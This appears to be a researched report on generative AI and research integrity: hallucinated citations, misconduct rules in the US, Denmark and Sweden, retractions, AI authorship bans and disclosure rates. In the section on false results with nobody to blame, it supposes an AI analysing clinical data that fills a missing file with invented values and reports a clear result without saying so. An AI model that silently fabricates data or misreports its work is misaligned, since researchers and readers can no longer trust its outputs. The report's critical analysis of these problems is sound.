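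Developers can use Retraction Watch's public database to remove retracted papers before training the next model. A model that searches the web can also find the retraction label if it opens the journal's page, but it may instead read an older copy or a review that repeats the claim. Neither approach helps with paper mill articles that journals don't retract, which Richardson and colleagues estimate will be about three in four.

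## Misconduct cases: fault, proof and penalties

Editors can retract thousands of papers without deciding who cheated, but universities, funders and national boards have to decide, and someone may lose a job or a grant as a result. Under their rules, the decision depends on what the accused person knew or ignored, which is hard to establish when an AI system produced the false material.

### The US rule

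The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds biomedical and behavioural research through agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Institutions that apply for this money must follow the department's misconduct rule, 42 CFR Part 93. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) revised the rule, and institutions have had to comply with the new version since 1 January 2026.

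Most US research funders follow a federal policy of 2000 that defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, according to *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, by David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini. Fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification includes manipulating materials or equipment and altering or omitting data. Plagiarism is using another person's ideas, results or words without credit. Honest error is not misconduct.

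To find someone guilty of misconduct, an institution must show that the conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community and that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not.

The previous version, from 2005, did not define the three states of mind. Acting intentionally now means acting with the aim of carrying out the act, and acting knowingly means being aware of it. Acting recklessly means proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". A laboratory head who suspects that a student invented measurements and publishes them without asking is reckless. A head who never suspected anything probably isn't, even if a more careful supervisor would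 have noticed.

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees these cases for HHS, states in its *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) that it is not enough to show that researchers should have taken more care, unless they knew of a risk in the particular circumstances. Committees find this distinction hard to apply, and *Defining “recklessness” in research misconduct proceedings* (2023) describes the difficulty as greatest when the accused is the senior author who supervised the work. Resnik and Hosseini know of only a few findings that rested on recklessness alone.

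Intent is often easier to infer, because intentional falsification leaves a pattern. ORI's examples include image manipulation and falsifications that all support the hypothesis. The displaced rows in Francesca Gino's spreadsheet also supported the hypothesis. Committees can also compare versions of a manuscript and read emails written at the time.

The institution has the burden of proof, but a researcher who claims honest error has to support that claim with evidence. Refusing to hand over records that the researcher claims to have, or destroying them after learning of the allegation, counts as evidence of misconduct.

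The researcher's institution first assesses whether an allegation is worth pursuing, then holds an inquiry and, if the evidence warrants it, a full investigation. The institution has 90 days to complete the inquiry but can take longer if it documents the reasons. After any internal appeal, it sends its record to ORI for review. HHS can then make its own finding and take administrative actions, the most severe of which is debarment, a ban on receiving federal funds. The institution decides separately what happens to the researcher's job.

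Few cases reach a federal finding. The number of findings depends on how many allegations ORI receives and how complex they are, according to Travis in *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*. Universities may have decided many more cases, but outsiders can't count them. HHS dropped a proposal to let ORI publish notices of university proceedings that ended without a federal finding.

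### What US agencies have said about AI

In May 2026, NIH warned grant applicants that using AI tools could raise misconduct concerns, such as copied text and hallucinated references (NIH, 2026). It also said it won't consider applications substantially developed by AI, which lets it reject an application without accusing anyone of misconduct.

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) followed with guidance on generative AI on 14 August. The guidance created no new offence. According to ORI's summary, universities must apply the existing rule to AI cases, and a committee may not base a finding on an AI detector alone. The consultancy Ankura describes the guidance in more detail in *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*. Disclosing the use of AI may help an accused researcher's defence but doesn't rule out a finding. Generating data with AI and concealing it may amount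 to fabrication or falsification.

### Testing a hallucinated reference against the rule

Suppose a scientist with an NIH grant has an LLM draft a paper, and the published version cites a study that doesn't exist. Fabrication is the only type of research misconduct that might cover the citation, and it applies only to data or results. The citation isn't plagiarism, because the author has credited someone for work that nobody did. Resnik and Hosseini also rule out falsification, because the LLM made up a reference rather than altering a real one.

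References are not usually data. The US government defines research data as recorded facts that scientists accept as necessary to validate findings, and a reference in the introduction to a laboratory study rarely meets that test. A systematic review is different because the cited studies are its data. Resnik and Hosseini imagine a review reporting that five of 100 articles mention a certain reaction to a drug. If an LLM invented all five, the author has made up the finding. ORI's August guidance makes a similar distinction, according to Ankura, so an inquiry into one fake reference in an introduction would probably end because the reference is not data.

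If the reference does count as data, the university has to ask how far the author departed from accepted practice. Citing a work that doesn't exist is plainly wrong, but the author may only have failed to look it up. Many researchers copy ready-formatted references without checking them, so an accused author could argue that this is normal. That argument would be weak for a systematic review, whose authors are supposed to have read the studies. Funding agencies' policies also help define accepted practice, and NIH's warning makes ignorance harder to excuse.

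State of mind is the most difficult part. Resnik and Hosseini argued in March 2026 that everyone knows LLMs invent references, so an author who doesn't check the output is indifferent to a known risk. But ORI's May guidance requires that the particular author knew of the risk. A clinician trying a chatbot for the first time might truthfully deny knowing, but a computer scientist could hardly do so. A training record or an email joking about fake citations could prove that the author knew. An author who ran the references through a checker was not indifferent, even if the checker missed a fake one.

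Proving that a reference is fake is easy, but proving who inserted it and what they knew is much harder. Ankura points out that the evidence may be in chat histories, on personal devices or on an AI company's servers. AI detectors are a poor substitute for that evidence. On one set of assumptions used earlier, about 85% of a detector's flags on journal articles were correct, which would be enough to show under a "more likely than not" standard that an LLM helped to write the text. But that isn't misconduct.

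Resnik and Hosseini acknowledge that their view might flood universities with allegations. They don't ask universities to search old papers for culprits, and they want penalties to reflect how serious and frequent the offence was.

### Retracting the paper and blaming the authors

An editor can decide whether to retract a paper without determining the author's state of mind. In a commentary accompanying the *Lancet* letter on fabricated references, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue for retracting every paper that contains one. They reason that authors are responsible for the whole paper and that retractions might make others check their references. A news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026) also quotes them as calling a fabricated reference "consistent with research misconduct".

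Other researchers disagree with them on retraction, on guilt, or on both. Retraction Watch collected several responses, and Grove (2026), in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, an article for Times Higher Education, reports others:

| Person | Should the journal retract? | Did the authors commit misconduct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bauchner and Rivara | Yes, always | Journals should treat it as misconduct |
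| David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University | Yes, even if it was unintentional | Perhaps, if it is repeated and intentional or reckless |
| Maxim Topaz, who led the audit | Only if the references are central to the conclusions | Many cases with one or two fakes are probably honest mistakes |
| David Resnik | It depends on the role of the reference | Possibly, if the reference serves as data and the author didn't check it |

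Bauchner and Rivara want retraction to serve partly as a deterrent, which conflicts with COPE's principle that retraction exists to correct the literature. Sanders makes a better argument for the same policy, asking why anyone should trust authors to have scrutinised their data if they didn't bother to check their references.

A fake reference is a good reason to look harder at a paper, but the editor can do that before deciding whether to retract it. If the authors can produce their data and the papers they cited, they have resolved most of the doubt, and a correction should be enough. If they can't, that is a stronger reason to retract than the fake reference. Retraction is the only sensible outcome for a review whose findings depend on invented studies, whether or not the author knew they were invented.

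Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, thinks that even the milder penalties are excessive. He compares a hallucinated reference to driving three miles an hour over the speed limit, and notes that errors creep in as papers pass between many co-authors. Like Hosseini, he worries more about real papers cited for claims they don't contain, but that doesn't excuse hallucinated references.

Renee Hoch of PLOS told Retraction Watch that PLOS doesn't automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because the definition includes "an element of intent" and institutions have to judge intent. US rules don't require intent in the everyday sense, since recklessness is enough. The National Science Foundation's Office of Inspector General (2021), which handles the agency's misconduct cases, calls recklessness one of three "degrees of intent", and Hoch may be using the word that way.

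### Denmark and Sweden

In Denmark and Sweden, a national board decides serious cases instead of the researcher's own university, which might be tempted to clear its staff. Under both countries' laws, gross negligence is enough for a finding of misconduct, and proving it doesn't generally require showing that the person knew of the risk.

The Danish Board on Research Misconduct first found misconduct in an AI case in May 2025. Hans Bonde, a sports historian at the University of Copenhagen, had submitted a manuscript whose introduction contained ten fictitious passages and references, one of which cited a work by "John Doe". The journal's editor noticed, and Bonde withdrew the manuscript. The board concluded unanimously that Bonde had constructed the material with AI, "at least" through gross negligence, according to B.T.'s *Professor brugte fiktive kilder lavet af kunstig intelligens* (2026).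 Bonde admits the mistake but denies misconduct. He says that it was his first use of AI in research and that the references were too absurd to harm anyone. Their absurdity suggests that he wasn't trying to deceive, but also that he hadn't read the introduction before submitting it.

Three months earlier, the same board had reached the opposite result in a case described in University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* It held that fictitious AI-generated references in a grant application were fabricated, but cleared the researchers, who had not written those sections themselves and had followed their institution's guidelines for reviewing the application. In Bonde's case, the board gave weight to the number of fictitious items and to his long experience.

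Bonde's lawyer asked the board in September 2026 to reopen the case, relying on a legal opinion by Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a Copenhagen law professor. University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling* (2026) reports the arguments, including one also made in the US debate, that background references are not data. Thomas Riis, another Copenhagen law professor, disagrees because the law's preparatory documents call for a broad reading of "data". The lawyer also objects that the board gave no weight to medical evidence about Bonde's personal situation, and cites a December 2025 decision in which the board found 38 instances of plagiarism in a PhD thesis but no misconduct, partly because most were in a background chapter.

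The last comparison is awkward for the board, even though plagiarism and fabrication are different offences. Bonde would probably have avoided a misconduct finding under the US rule, because the references were in an introduction and a university would have struggled to prove that a first-time user knew the risk.

Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis* reports that Sweden's board also found misconduct in a thesis with 14 fabricated references. The researcher denied using AI, blamed stress and reference software, and said the citations in the text were correct and only the reference list was wrong. The researcher received a reprimand but kept the doctorate because the examiners had already approved the thesis.

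In 2026 the Swedish board dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. The complaint alleged that her book *The AI Paradox* contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. According to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use in recent book* (2026), Dignum denied that any references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". The Lund researcher's defence was similar, so these two cases are not enough to show where the board draws the line.

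A national board doesn't guarantee a heavy penalty. Bonde retired shortly before the Danish ruling, and the University of Copenhagen would not say whether the ruling had any consequences for him. The University of Borås' *Research misconduct investigation* describes another Swedish case, in which a researcher resigned while the university was referring new suspicions to the board.

### Harsher penalties in Asia

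Some governments and universities no longer accept slow investigations and light penalties. According to Grove, universities in China have sacked several senior scientists after allegations by a blogger. An October 2026 headline in Retraction Watch described an intensifying crackdown on misconduct there. Vietnam's science ministry now requires organisations to have rules against misconduct, and recommends that they reclaim funding and ban offenders from future projects.

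India is attaching penalties to retractions. Its main research funder will require applicants to declare any retractions from the past five years and the reasons for them, and its national university ranking will mark down institutions with many retractions. Achal Agrawal, who founded India Research Watch and lobbied for the funding rule, accepts that the rule will sometimes be unfair but thinks it necessary while universities reward quantity.

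The Indian rules are faster than a misconduct investigation because they don't require a finding of guilt. Their weakness is that a retraction can follow an honest error and often depends on the authors requesting or agreeing to it. Sholto David, a sleuth who works at a biotech company in Oxford, thinks that penalising institutions would discourage them from retracting their own bad research. A grant panel can at least read the reasons in the declaration, whereas a ranking that counts retractions doesn't distinguish a university that corrects its record from one that publishes fakes.

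### Making the institution pay

In the United States, an institution may also have to pay over false research under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A private person who knows of a false claim for federal money can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. David identified altered images in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, a Harvard-affiliated hospital and research centre, which settled for $15 million. Grove reports that David received part of the money. The Act generally gives a whistleblower 15% to 30%, which would be $2.25 million to $4.5 million of this settlement.

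The False Claims Act defines "knowingly" more broadly than the misconduct rule does, including deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so an institution can still be liable if it avoids finding out. A settlement also doesn't require a committee to agree on who altered which image. But the Act applies only where federal money is involved, which excludes most of the papers that paper mills sell abroad.

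### False results with nobody to blame

Kayte Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, expects generative AI to increase unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Rules based on state of mind handle this badly. Suppose an AI system analysing a clinical dataset fails to load one file, fills the gap with plausible values and reports a clear result. The scientist suspects nothing and publishes it. The scientist neither intended to publish invented data nor knew the data were invented, and was not reckless because they knew of no risk.

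In the past, when supervisors published invented data in good faith, a student or colleague had usually invented it, and the university could find that person guilty of misconduct. When an AI system invents the data, there may be no such person. The University of Oregon's *Allegations of Research Misconduct/Research Integrity* covers misconduct committed through AI-based tools, so a researcher cannot simply blame the software. But the university must still prove that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

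The gap will probably narrow for hallucinated references, since fewer researchers can say they had never heard of them. It may widen for data analysis, because if an AI system is right 99 times out of 100, trusting it looks less like indifference, and the rare result it makes up is harder to spot.

A gross negligence standard would catch more careless researchers, though the Danish grant application shows that it still leaves some fabrications with no one found responsible. Some venues no longer consider intent. The preprint server arXiv, for example, imposes a one-year ban for hallucinated references. Universities could take the simpler step of adopting an AI policy, which ORI doesn't require. A policy that warns researchers about invented data and tells them what to check would make it much harder for them to claim later that they didn't know the risk.

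A committee would also need a record of what the AI system did. According to Ankura, ORI's guidance doesn't specify which AI-generated materials researchers should keep. The rule treats destroying records as evidence of misconduct if the researcher already knew of the allegation. Someone who cleared a chat history a year before the allegation may have done nothing wrong, but may have deleted the only evidence of where a number came from.

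## Why journals hold authors, not AI systems, responsible

Universities work out who was at fault after something has gone wrong, but journals settle part of the question in advance by requiring every author to agree to answer for the paper. An AI system can't make that agreement, so journals hold the human authors responsible for whatever it contributed.

### Credit in exchange for answering

Authors get credit for a paper, which counts towards jobs and grants. In return, journals expect them to explain the work to anyone who questions it and to take the consequences if it proves unsound. Someone who buys an author slot from a paper mill gets the credit but can't explain the experiments, because somebody else invented them.

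ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* lists four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them:

- a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the study, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
- drafting the paper or "reviewing it critically for important intellectual content"
- final approval of the published version
- agreement "to be accountable for all aspects of the work", by making sure that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part get a proper investigation and an answer

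In accepting accountability, authors promise to help get an answer when someone doubts a number in their paper, but they don't guarantee that every number is right. ICMJE also expects authors to know which colleague is responsible for which part and to have confidence in the integrity of their colleagues' work. It evidently assumes that authors divide up a study and can't each check all of it.

Raising money, providing general supervision or polishing the language doesn't qualify someone as an author, and ICMJE recommends acknowledging these contributions instead. It also warns against using the criteria to exclude people. Anyone who made a substantial contribution to the study should get the chance to review and approve the draft.

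Nobody outside the research team routinely checks authorship claims. ICMJE lets authors decide who qualifies and refers disputes they can't settle to their institution instead of the editor.

An author list doesn't show who did what, so many journals also print contribution statements. The usual format, CRediT, has 14 roles, such as "formal analysis" and "writing – original draft", but none for answering for the paper. In 1997 Drummond Rennie, then a deputy editor of *JAMA*, and two colleagues proposed that journals list contributors and their tasks, and also name one or more guarantors who would answer for the whole paper.

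The *BMJ* still asks for a guarantor, but ICMJE's criteria don't mention one. The nearest equivalent is the corresponding author, who deals with the journal and should stay available to answer critics after publication, but has primary responsibility only for correspondence. Some teams appoint a guarantor without using the word. In *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine*, a review article, the lead author "assumes primary responsibility for the scientific and ethical integrity" of the paper.

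### ChatGPT on the author list

In January 2023, *Nature* reported that at least four papers and preprints had credited ChatGPT or its predecessor GPT-3 as an author. One was a preprint that tested ChatGPT on the US medical licensing exam, and the version later published in a journal did not list ChatGPT as an author. Another was an editorial in a nursing education journal, whose editor said that the credit was a mistake.

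*Nature* and *Science* ruled out AI authors within weeks. *Science* also banned AI-generated text at first, but lifted that ban later that year. COPE followed that February, joining the World Association of Medical Editors and the JAMA Network. It reasoned that AI tools can't take responsibility for the work and, because they aren't legal entities, can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's statement in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and the Geological Society of America's *Authorship and Artificial Intelligence Tools Policy* gives the same reasons. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 and still bars chatbots from authorship.

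Journals argue that a paper needs authors who will answer for it. They have to approve the final text, respond to questions, declare interests that might have biased them, and bear a penalty if they did something wrong. An AI system can't do these things in the required sense, so it can't be an author, and the people who used it are responsible for what it contributed.

The words "in the required sense" matter because a chatbot can produce the right answers to a form. In 2022, the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström described in *Scientific American* how she had GPT-3 write a paper about itself and then submitted it to a journal. The submission form included questions about whether all the authors consented to publication and whether they had conflicts of interest. Thunström put the questions to GPT-3, which answered that it consented and had no conflicts.

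A person's approval matters because the person could refuse and has something to lose by agreeing. GPT-3 had nothing to lose, and a differently worded question might have produced a refusal. Its answer about conflicts of interest was also inadequate. A model owns no shares, but its developer may have a large stake in the results of a paper that compares chatbots, and the model can't declare that interest on the developer's behalf.

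AI systems do better at answering questions. Given the code and the logs, a current model could probably explain an analysis more fully than a supervisor who never opened the files. But questions about a paper can arrive ten years after publication, when the developer may have retired the model.

Being subject to penalties is the hardest requirement for an AI system to meet. Dismissal, loss of funding and a damaged reputation do not matter to a model, but they can matter to a company. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI, not the internal model that had produced the mathematics, withdrew three papers because of a sign error.

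Some journals also cite AI's limited abilities. Prospectiva's *Artificial Intelligence Generated Content* holds that AI tools can't start original research without direction from human authors. This is a poor basis for a rule because it weakens as models improve, while the argument from accountability doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

### Human authors who can't answer

Journals already credit some authors who fail the same requirements. If a researcher dies before a paper is finished, journals usually keep the name and mark it with a symbol, although the researcher can't approve the text or explain it. In 2015 two teams at CERN's particle collider published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors. ICMJE expects every author in a large group to have full confidence in the others' work, but in a group that size this can only mean confidence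 in the group's procedures.

Honorary authors are a less respectable exception. They are usually senior people whose names go on papers they contributed little to. A survey of authors in six leading medical journals, published in the *BMJ* in 2011, suggested that about 18% of articles had at least one honorary author.

In 2022 a journal retracted a paper on brain injury by Briones, Woods and Rogozinska because it contained duplicated blots. According to the *Retraction Note* (2022), Rogozinska stated that she had not been involved in preparing the manuscript, and the publisher could not reach Woods. In practice, that left only Briones to answer for the paper.

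The usual penalties may not work on human authors, either. Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student* (2026) describes a paper with non-existent references in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. The student was its only author and gave a public school system as the affiliation, so there was no university to investigate the case and no grant to withdraw.

Journals tolerate dead and honorary authors because another author can usually answer for the paper. That seems to support the rule that every paper needs at least one answerable author, which is weaker than the rule journals state. Under this rule, a team could list an AI system beside its human members, just as it can list a dead colleague.

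Listing an AI system as an author differs from listing a colleague who has died. The colleague did the work expecting to answer for it, and the credit still matters to family and former students. An AI system gains nothing from credit, and listing it would give the human authors something to blame. This practical worry is a better reason than the formal criteria to keep AI systems off author lists, even when a person signs too.

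### What an author list without AI gets wrong

The case for listing AI systems as authors is mainly about accuracy. Readers take an author list as a rough record of who did the work. If a model plans the analysis, writes the code and drafts the text, and the only listed author typed a few instructions and approved the result, a hiring committee would credit that person with the model's skills. Editors consider it a serious fault, called ghost authorship, to leave out a person who did that much. Crediting the AI in the acknowledgements does little to solve the problem, because databases and CVs include the author list but not the acknowledgements.

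Defenders of the current rule may reply that a paper can record credit and responsibility separately. ICMJE already asks authors to report AI writing help in the acknowledgements and AI data analysis in the methods section. Scientists have long reported statistics software in the methods section without listing it as a co-author. A contribution statement could go further by crediting a model with the formal analysis and naming the person who verified it.

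Ordinary contribution statements don't yet name the person who checked an AI system's work. *Synergistic chemo‑sonic activation for enhanced magnesium extraction from serpentine*, by Norouzpour, Santos and Chiang, lists each person's roles, so a reader can see that Norouzpour did the formal analysis. Its separate AI declaration states only that "the authors" used Microsoft Copilot to improve the writing and to proofread. Naming the individual hardly matters for proofreading, but if Copilot had run the analysis, a reader would want to know which of the three had checked it.

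Even with a perfect contribution statement, a hiring committee would still count the paper in full. As AI does more of the work, a name on the author list will increasingly mean that the person vouches for the paper, as it already does for most of the 5,000 Higgs authors. Committees will need other evidence of what an applicant can do.

### Two reference lists nobody checked

In September 2025 *PNAS* published a commentary by researchers at Ariel University and Tel Aviv University on immune structures in the membranes around the ageing brain. The journal retracted it on 6 July 2026. According to 李 and 梅 (2026, *谁的锅*, roughly "Whose Fault?"), the researchers acknowledged using Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and submitting the result without checking it. Most of the dozen or so references don't appear in any public database. The researchers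 had also made a figure with generative AI, which *PNAS* forbids unless the software is itself the subject of the research.

Each reference to be formatted had one correct entry, which free reference software can retrieve. If the authors started with genuine identifiers, they had presumably chosen real papers, so this looks more like carelessness than an attempt to pad the list. But a commentary reports no data of its own, so readers had little to check except the references.

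This outcome of AI formatting is avoidable. The sports medicine review used Claude for the same job, and its team reports then checking every reference against the original record.

In the University of Hong Kong case, the first author was a doctoral student, Bai Yiming, and the corresponding author was the student's supervisor, Paul Yip, a professor and associate dean. A Springer Nature journal published their paper, "Forty Years of Fertility Transition in Hong Kong", in October 2025. Someone on social media then repeated a friend's claim that many of its references were fake. The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025) later reported that at least 20 of the 61 references seemed not to exist, and The Standard's *HKU PhD students paper under investigation over suspected AI generated references* put the number of questionable ones at about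 24.

Yip apologised on behalf of himself and Bai. *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Yip said Bai had used AI to help with the references and failed to verify them, and that he himself had learned of the problem only when the allegations spread online. But one of the disputed references listed Yip as a co-author, and The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation* reports that the paper could not be found in the journal issue cited. People are likely to notice an unfamiliar paper under their own name, so Yip probably hadn't read the list closely.

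At first, a notice about the paper stated that the errors did not affect its main conclusions. On 14 November Springer Nature added an editor's note announcing an investigation, and the journal retracted the paper on 15 December, two months after publishing it. The university announced its own findings two days later. The Standard's *HKU professor steps down after probe finds AI generated fake references* reports that Yip asked for the retraction and resigned as associate dean and from research-related roles, that Bai faced disciplinary proceedings, and that the university would require all its researchers to take training and assessments on AI use.

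If Yip's account is right, a US university would have struggled to find him guilty of misconduct, since he would not have known of any particular risk. He gave up the posts anyway. That seems a reasonable outcome for someone with a leading role in other people's research. It also roughly fits the authorship bargain, since he took credit as corresponding author and bore some of the consequences.

### Answering for a colleague's AI use

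Bauchner and Rivara, former medical editors, hold every author responsible for the whole paper. Their principle is stricter than ICMJE's, which asks authors to make sure questions get answered.

It is fair to hold every co-author strictly responsible for a paper's reference list, because each of them can see the list and look up the entries. Checking the 61 references in the Hong Kong paper at two minutes each would have taken one person about two hours.

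Colleagues can't see other uses of AI. A co-author who reads the finished manuscript can't tell that someone let a model fill in missing measurements, and may not know that a model was used at all. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* describes an author who asked ChatGPT to make sure there were no mistakes in the references, which he said caused the fabricated reference. The paper disclosed only help with "partial language editing", so a colleague who relied on that statement had no particular reason to recheck the references.

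The risk also grows with team size if authors make mistakes independently. For example, if each of ten authors has a 2% chance of leaving unchecked AI output in their part, the paper has an 18% chance of containing some. Real teams may do better, since Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of hallucinated references in papers by small teams. This may be because colleagues catch each other's mistakes, or because large teams are more common in fields that use LLMs less.

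When people share responsibility for a paper, it can happen that none of them can explain its errors. In May 2026 the two editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* and their deputy published an editorial on academic freedom. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) found that at least nine of its 31 references either didn't exist or listed the wrong journal or authors. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reported that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three for details, but their responses didn't resolve the concerns. The publisher retracted the editorial on 12 November without publicly establishing which of them had added the references or whether an LLM had written them.

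A retraction necessarily affects every author, because they share one paper. Harvard geneticist George Church received his first retraction in 2025 after an internal review at a different university, where several co-authors worked (Retraction Watch, *Genomics pioneer George Church earns first retraction for anti-aging gene therapy paper*, 2025). It is also fair to expect every author to help answer questions. Punishment, however, should depend on what each person did or could have seen. A penalty on every co-author, such as arXiv's ban for hallucinated references, is easy to defend when the fault was visible in the manuscript but hard to defend when it was in one person's analysis files.

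Teams could make the rule more workable by telling each other, before submission, which tasks they gave to AI and how they checked the results. The contribution statement could then name whoever verified each part, and a guarantor could keep the logs. This would slightly extend an existing duty, since ICMJE already expects authors to know who is responsible for what. It would not help against a colleague who lies, but co-authors who had asked and kept the answer could show that they had been careful, which the three editors apparently could not.

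## Disclosure of AI use: the rules and how often they are followed

Readers and reviewers usually can't ask authors which tasks they gave to an AI system, so they depend on disclosure statements, in which authors describe how they used AI. Most leading journals now require these statements, but authors seldom provide them except in computer science, where many are too vague to be useful.

### What journals and conferences ask for

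He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. About 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI in writing. Of these, 3,556 allowed it but required disclosure, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

Journals differ on where authors should disclose AI use. The most common place is the methods section, followed by a separate section before the references and then the acknowledgements. For meeting abstracts, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2025) asks authors to describe any AI used in the study under methods and to disclose AI-written text in a sentence at the end. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Technology*, the policy of the Canadian medical journal BCMJ, requires disclosure in both the acknowledgements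 and the cover letter, which only the journal sees.

Publishers also differ on what authors must report. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, describes disclosing AI use "except for copyediting" as an emerging standard, though some publishers want any use disclosed. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, only encourages authors to be transparent, according to Physics World. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that *JAMA* now bans AI-generated references, opinion pieces and letters, and requires specific disclosure of the uses it still allows.

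Computer science conferences are no clearer. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 top conferences, and 29 of those policies borrowed closely from a professional society's. Of the four main societies, AAAI and IEEE ask authors to disclose any use of generative AI, while ACM and ACL give some guidance on which uses need disclosing. None of the four specifies what details a disclosure should contain. An author who had an LLM shorten some sentences would have to disclose this under AAAI's rule, but not at a journal that exempts copyediting.

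### How many authors comply

He and Bu also estimated how much of the writing in the journals they studied came from AI, based on how often certain adjectives appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers. The estimated share rose steeply from 2023, about equally fast in journals with and without policies.

This is weaker evidence against the policies than the paper's title suggests. Of the journals that require disclosure, 96.8% let authors use AI for writing and editing, so there is little reason to expect their rules to reduce that use. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy. If a journal adopted one in December 2024, most of its papers in the sample would have appeared before the policy existed.

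Disclosure rates are a better test of whether authors follow the rules. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 (0.1%) whose authors disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, when an estimated 17% or so of papers showed signs of AI use. He and Bu conclude that only one in 40 papers with such signs disclosed it.

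This ratio probably overstates how many authors broke a rule. It is an estimate for a whole group of papers, and the method can't distinguish generated paragraphs from corrected grammar, which many journals don't ask authors to disclose. He and Bu also counted only statements in the methods and acknowledgements, so they would have missed any in a separate section before the references or in a cover letter. But even if they missed nine statements in ten, there would still be four papers with signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

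Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with AI policies, about the same as those journals' share of the sample. This is a small number of papers, but there is no evidence here that a policy in the author guidelines makes disclosure more likely.

Studies of individual publishers also found large gaps between detected AI use and disclosure. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a detector on 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*. Of the 195 articles it flagged, only six (3.1%) included a disclosure that an LLM had been used for writing. At the AACR's journals, Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, detected AI-generated text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers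 and Peer Reviews*, quotes *Nature*'s report that less than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the AACR required it.

### Asking authors directly

Some venues ask every author about AI use at submission instead of relying on authors to read the guidelines. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, did this for its 2026 meeting, requiring authors to disclose any use of an LLM both on the submission form and in the paper. EMNLP, a language-technology conference, accepted disclosure in either the paper or a checklist. Mohapatra and Pruthi counted the resulting statements. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues did the same for medical journals in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, as did AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*.

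| Venue | How it asks | Share disclosing AI use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He and Bu's sample, since 2023 | Mostly through author guidelines | 0.1% of published papers |
| 13 JAMA Network journals, September 2023 to May 2025 | Compulsory question at submission | 2.7% of manuscripts |
| 49 BMJ Group journals, April to November 2024 | Compulsory disclosure at submission | 5.7% of manuscripts |
| EMNLP 2025 | In the paper or a checklist | 40% of accepted papers |
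| ICLR 2026 | In the paper and on the form | 64% of submissions |

Asking authors directly whether they used AI seems to get more disclosures than author guidelines do. But ICLR and BMJ Group both asked directly, and ICLR's disclosure rate is more than ten times BMJ Group's. ICLR's papers were submitted about a year later, and computer scientists tend to be more open about using AI. ICLR also warned that it could reject a paper without review for breaking the policy. A direct question probably works best where colleagues already regard AI use as normal and authors think not disclosing it is risky.

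Readers may also never see what authors disclose on a form. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to *JAMA Network Open*, but Wolfrath and colleagues found that only 15 of its published articles (0.2%) disclosed AI help with writing. The two figures cover different periods, and the form also asked about other uses, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the journal rejected many of the manuscripts or did not print all of the answers.

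ICLR had no easy way to check the answers. ICLR (2026) reports that it enforced its AI policies largely by flagging reviews that LLMs seemed to have written and finding references to works that don't exist. Neither method depends on what authors disclosed.

### What the statements contain

Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists what AI use authors should disclose and compared the answers with 13,867 disclosure statements from the two conferences. Respondents rated the need to disclose AI use in 21 tasks from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic datasets scored 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5.

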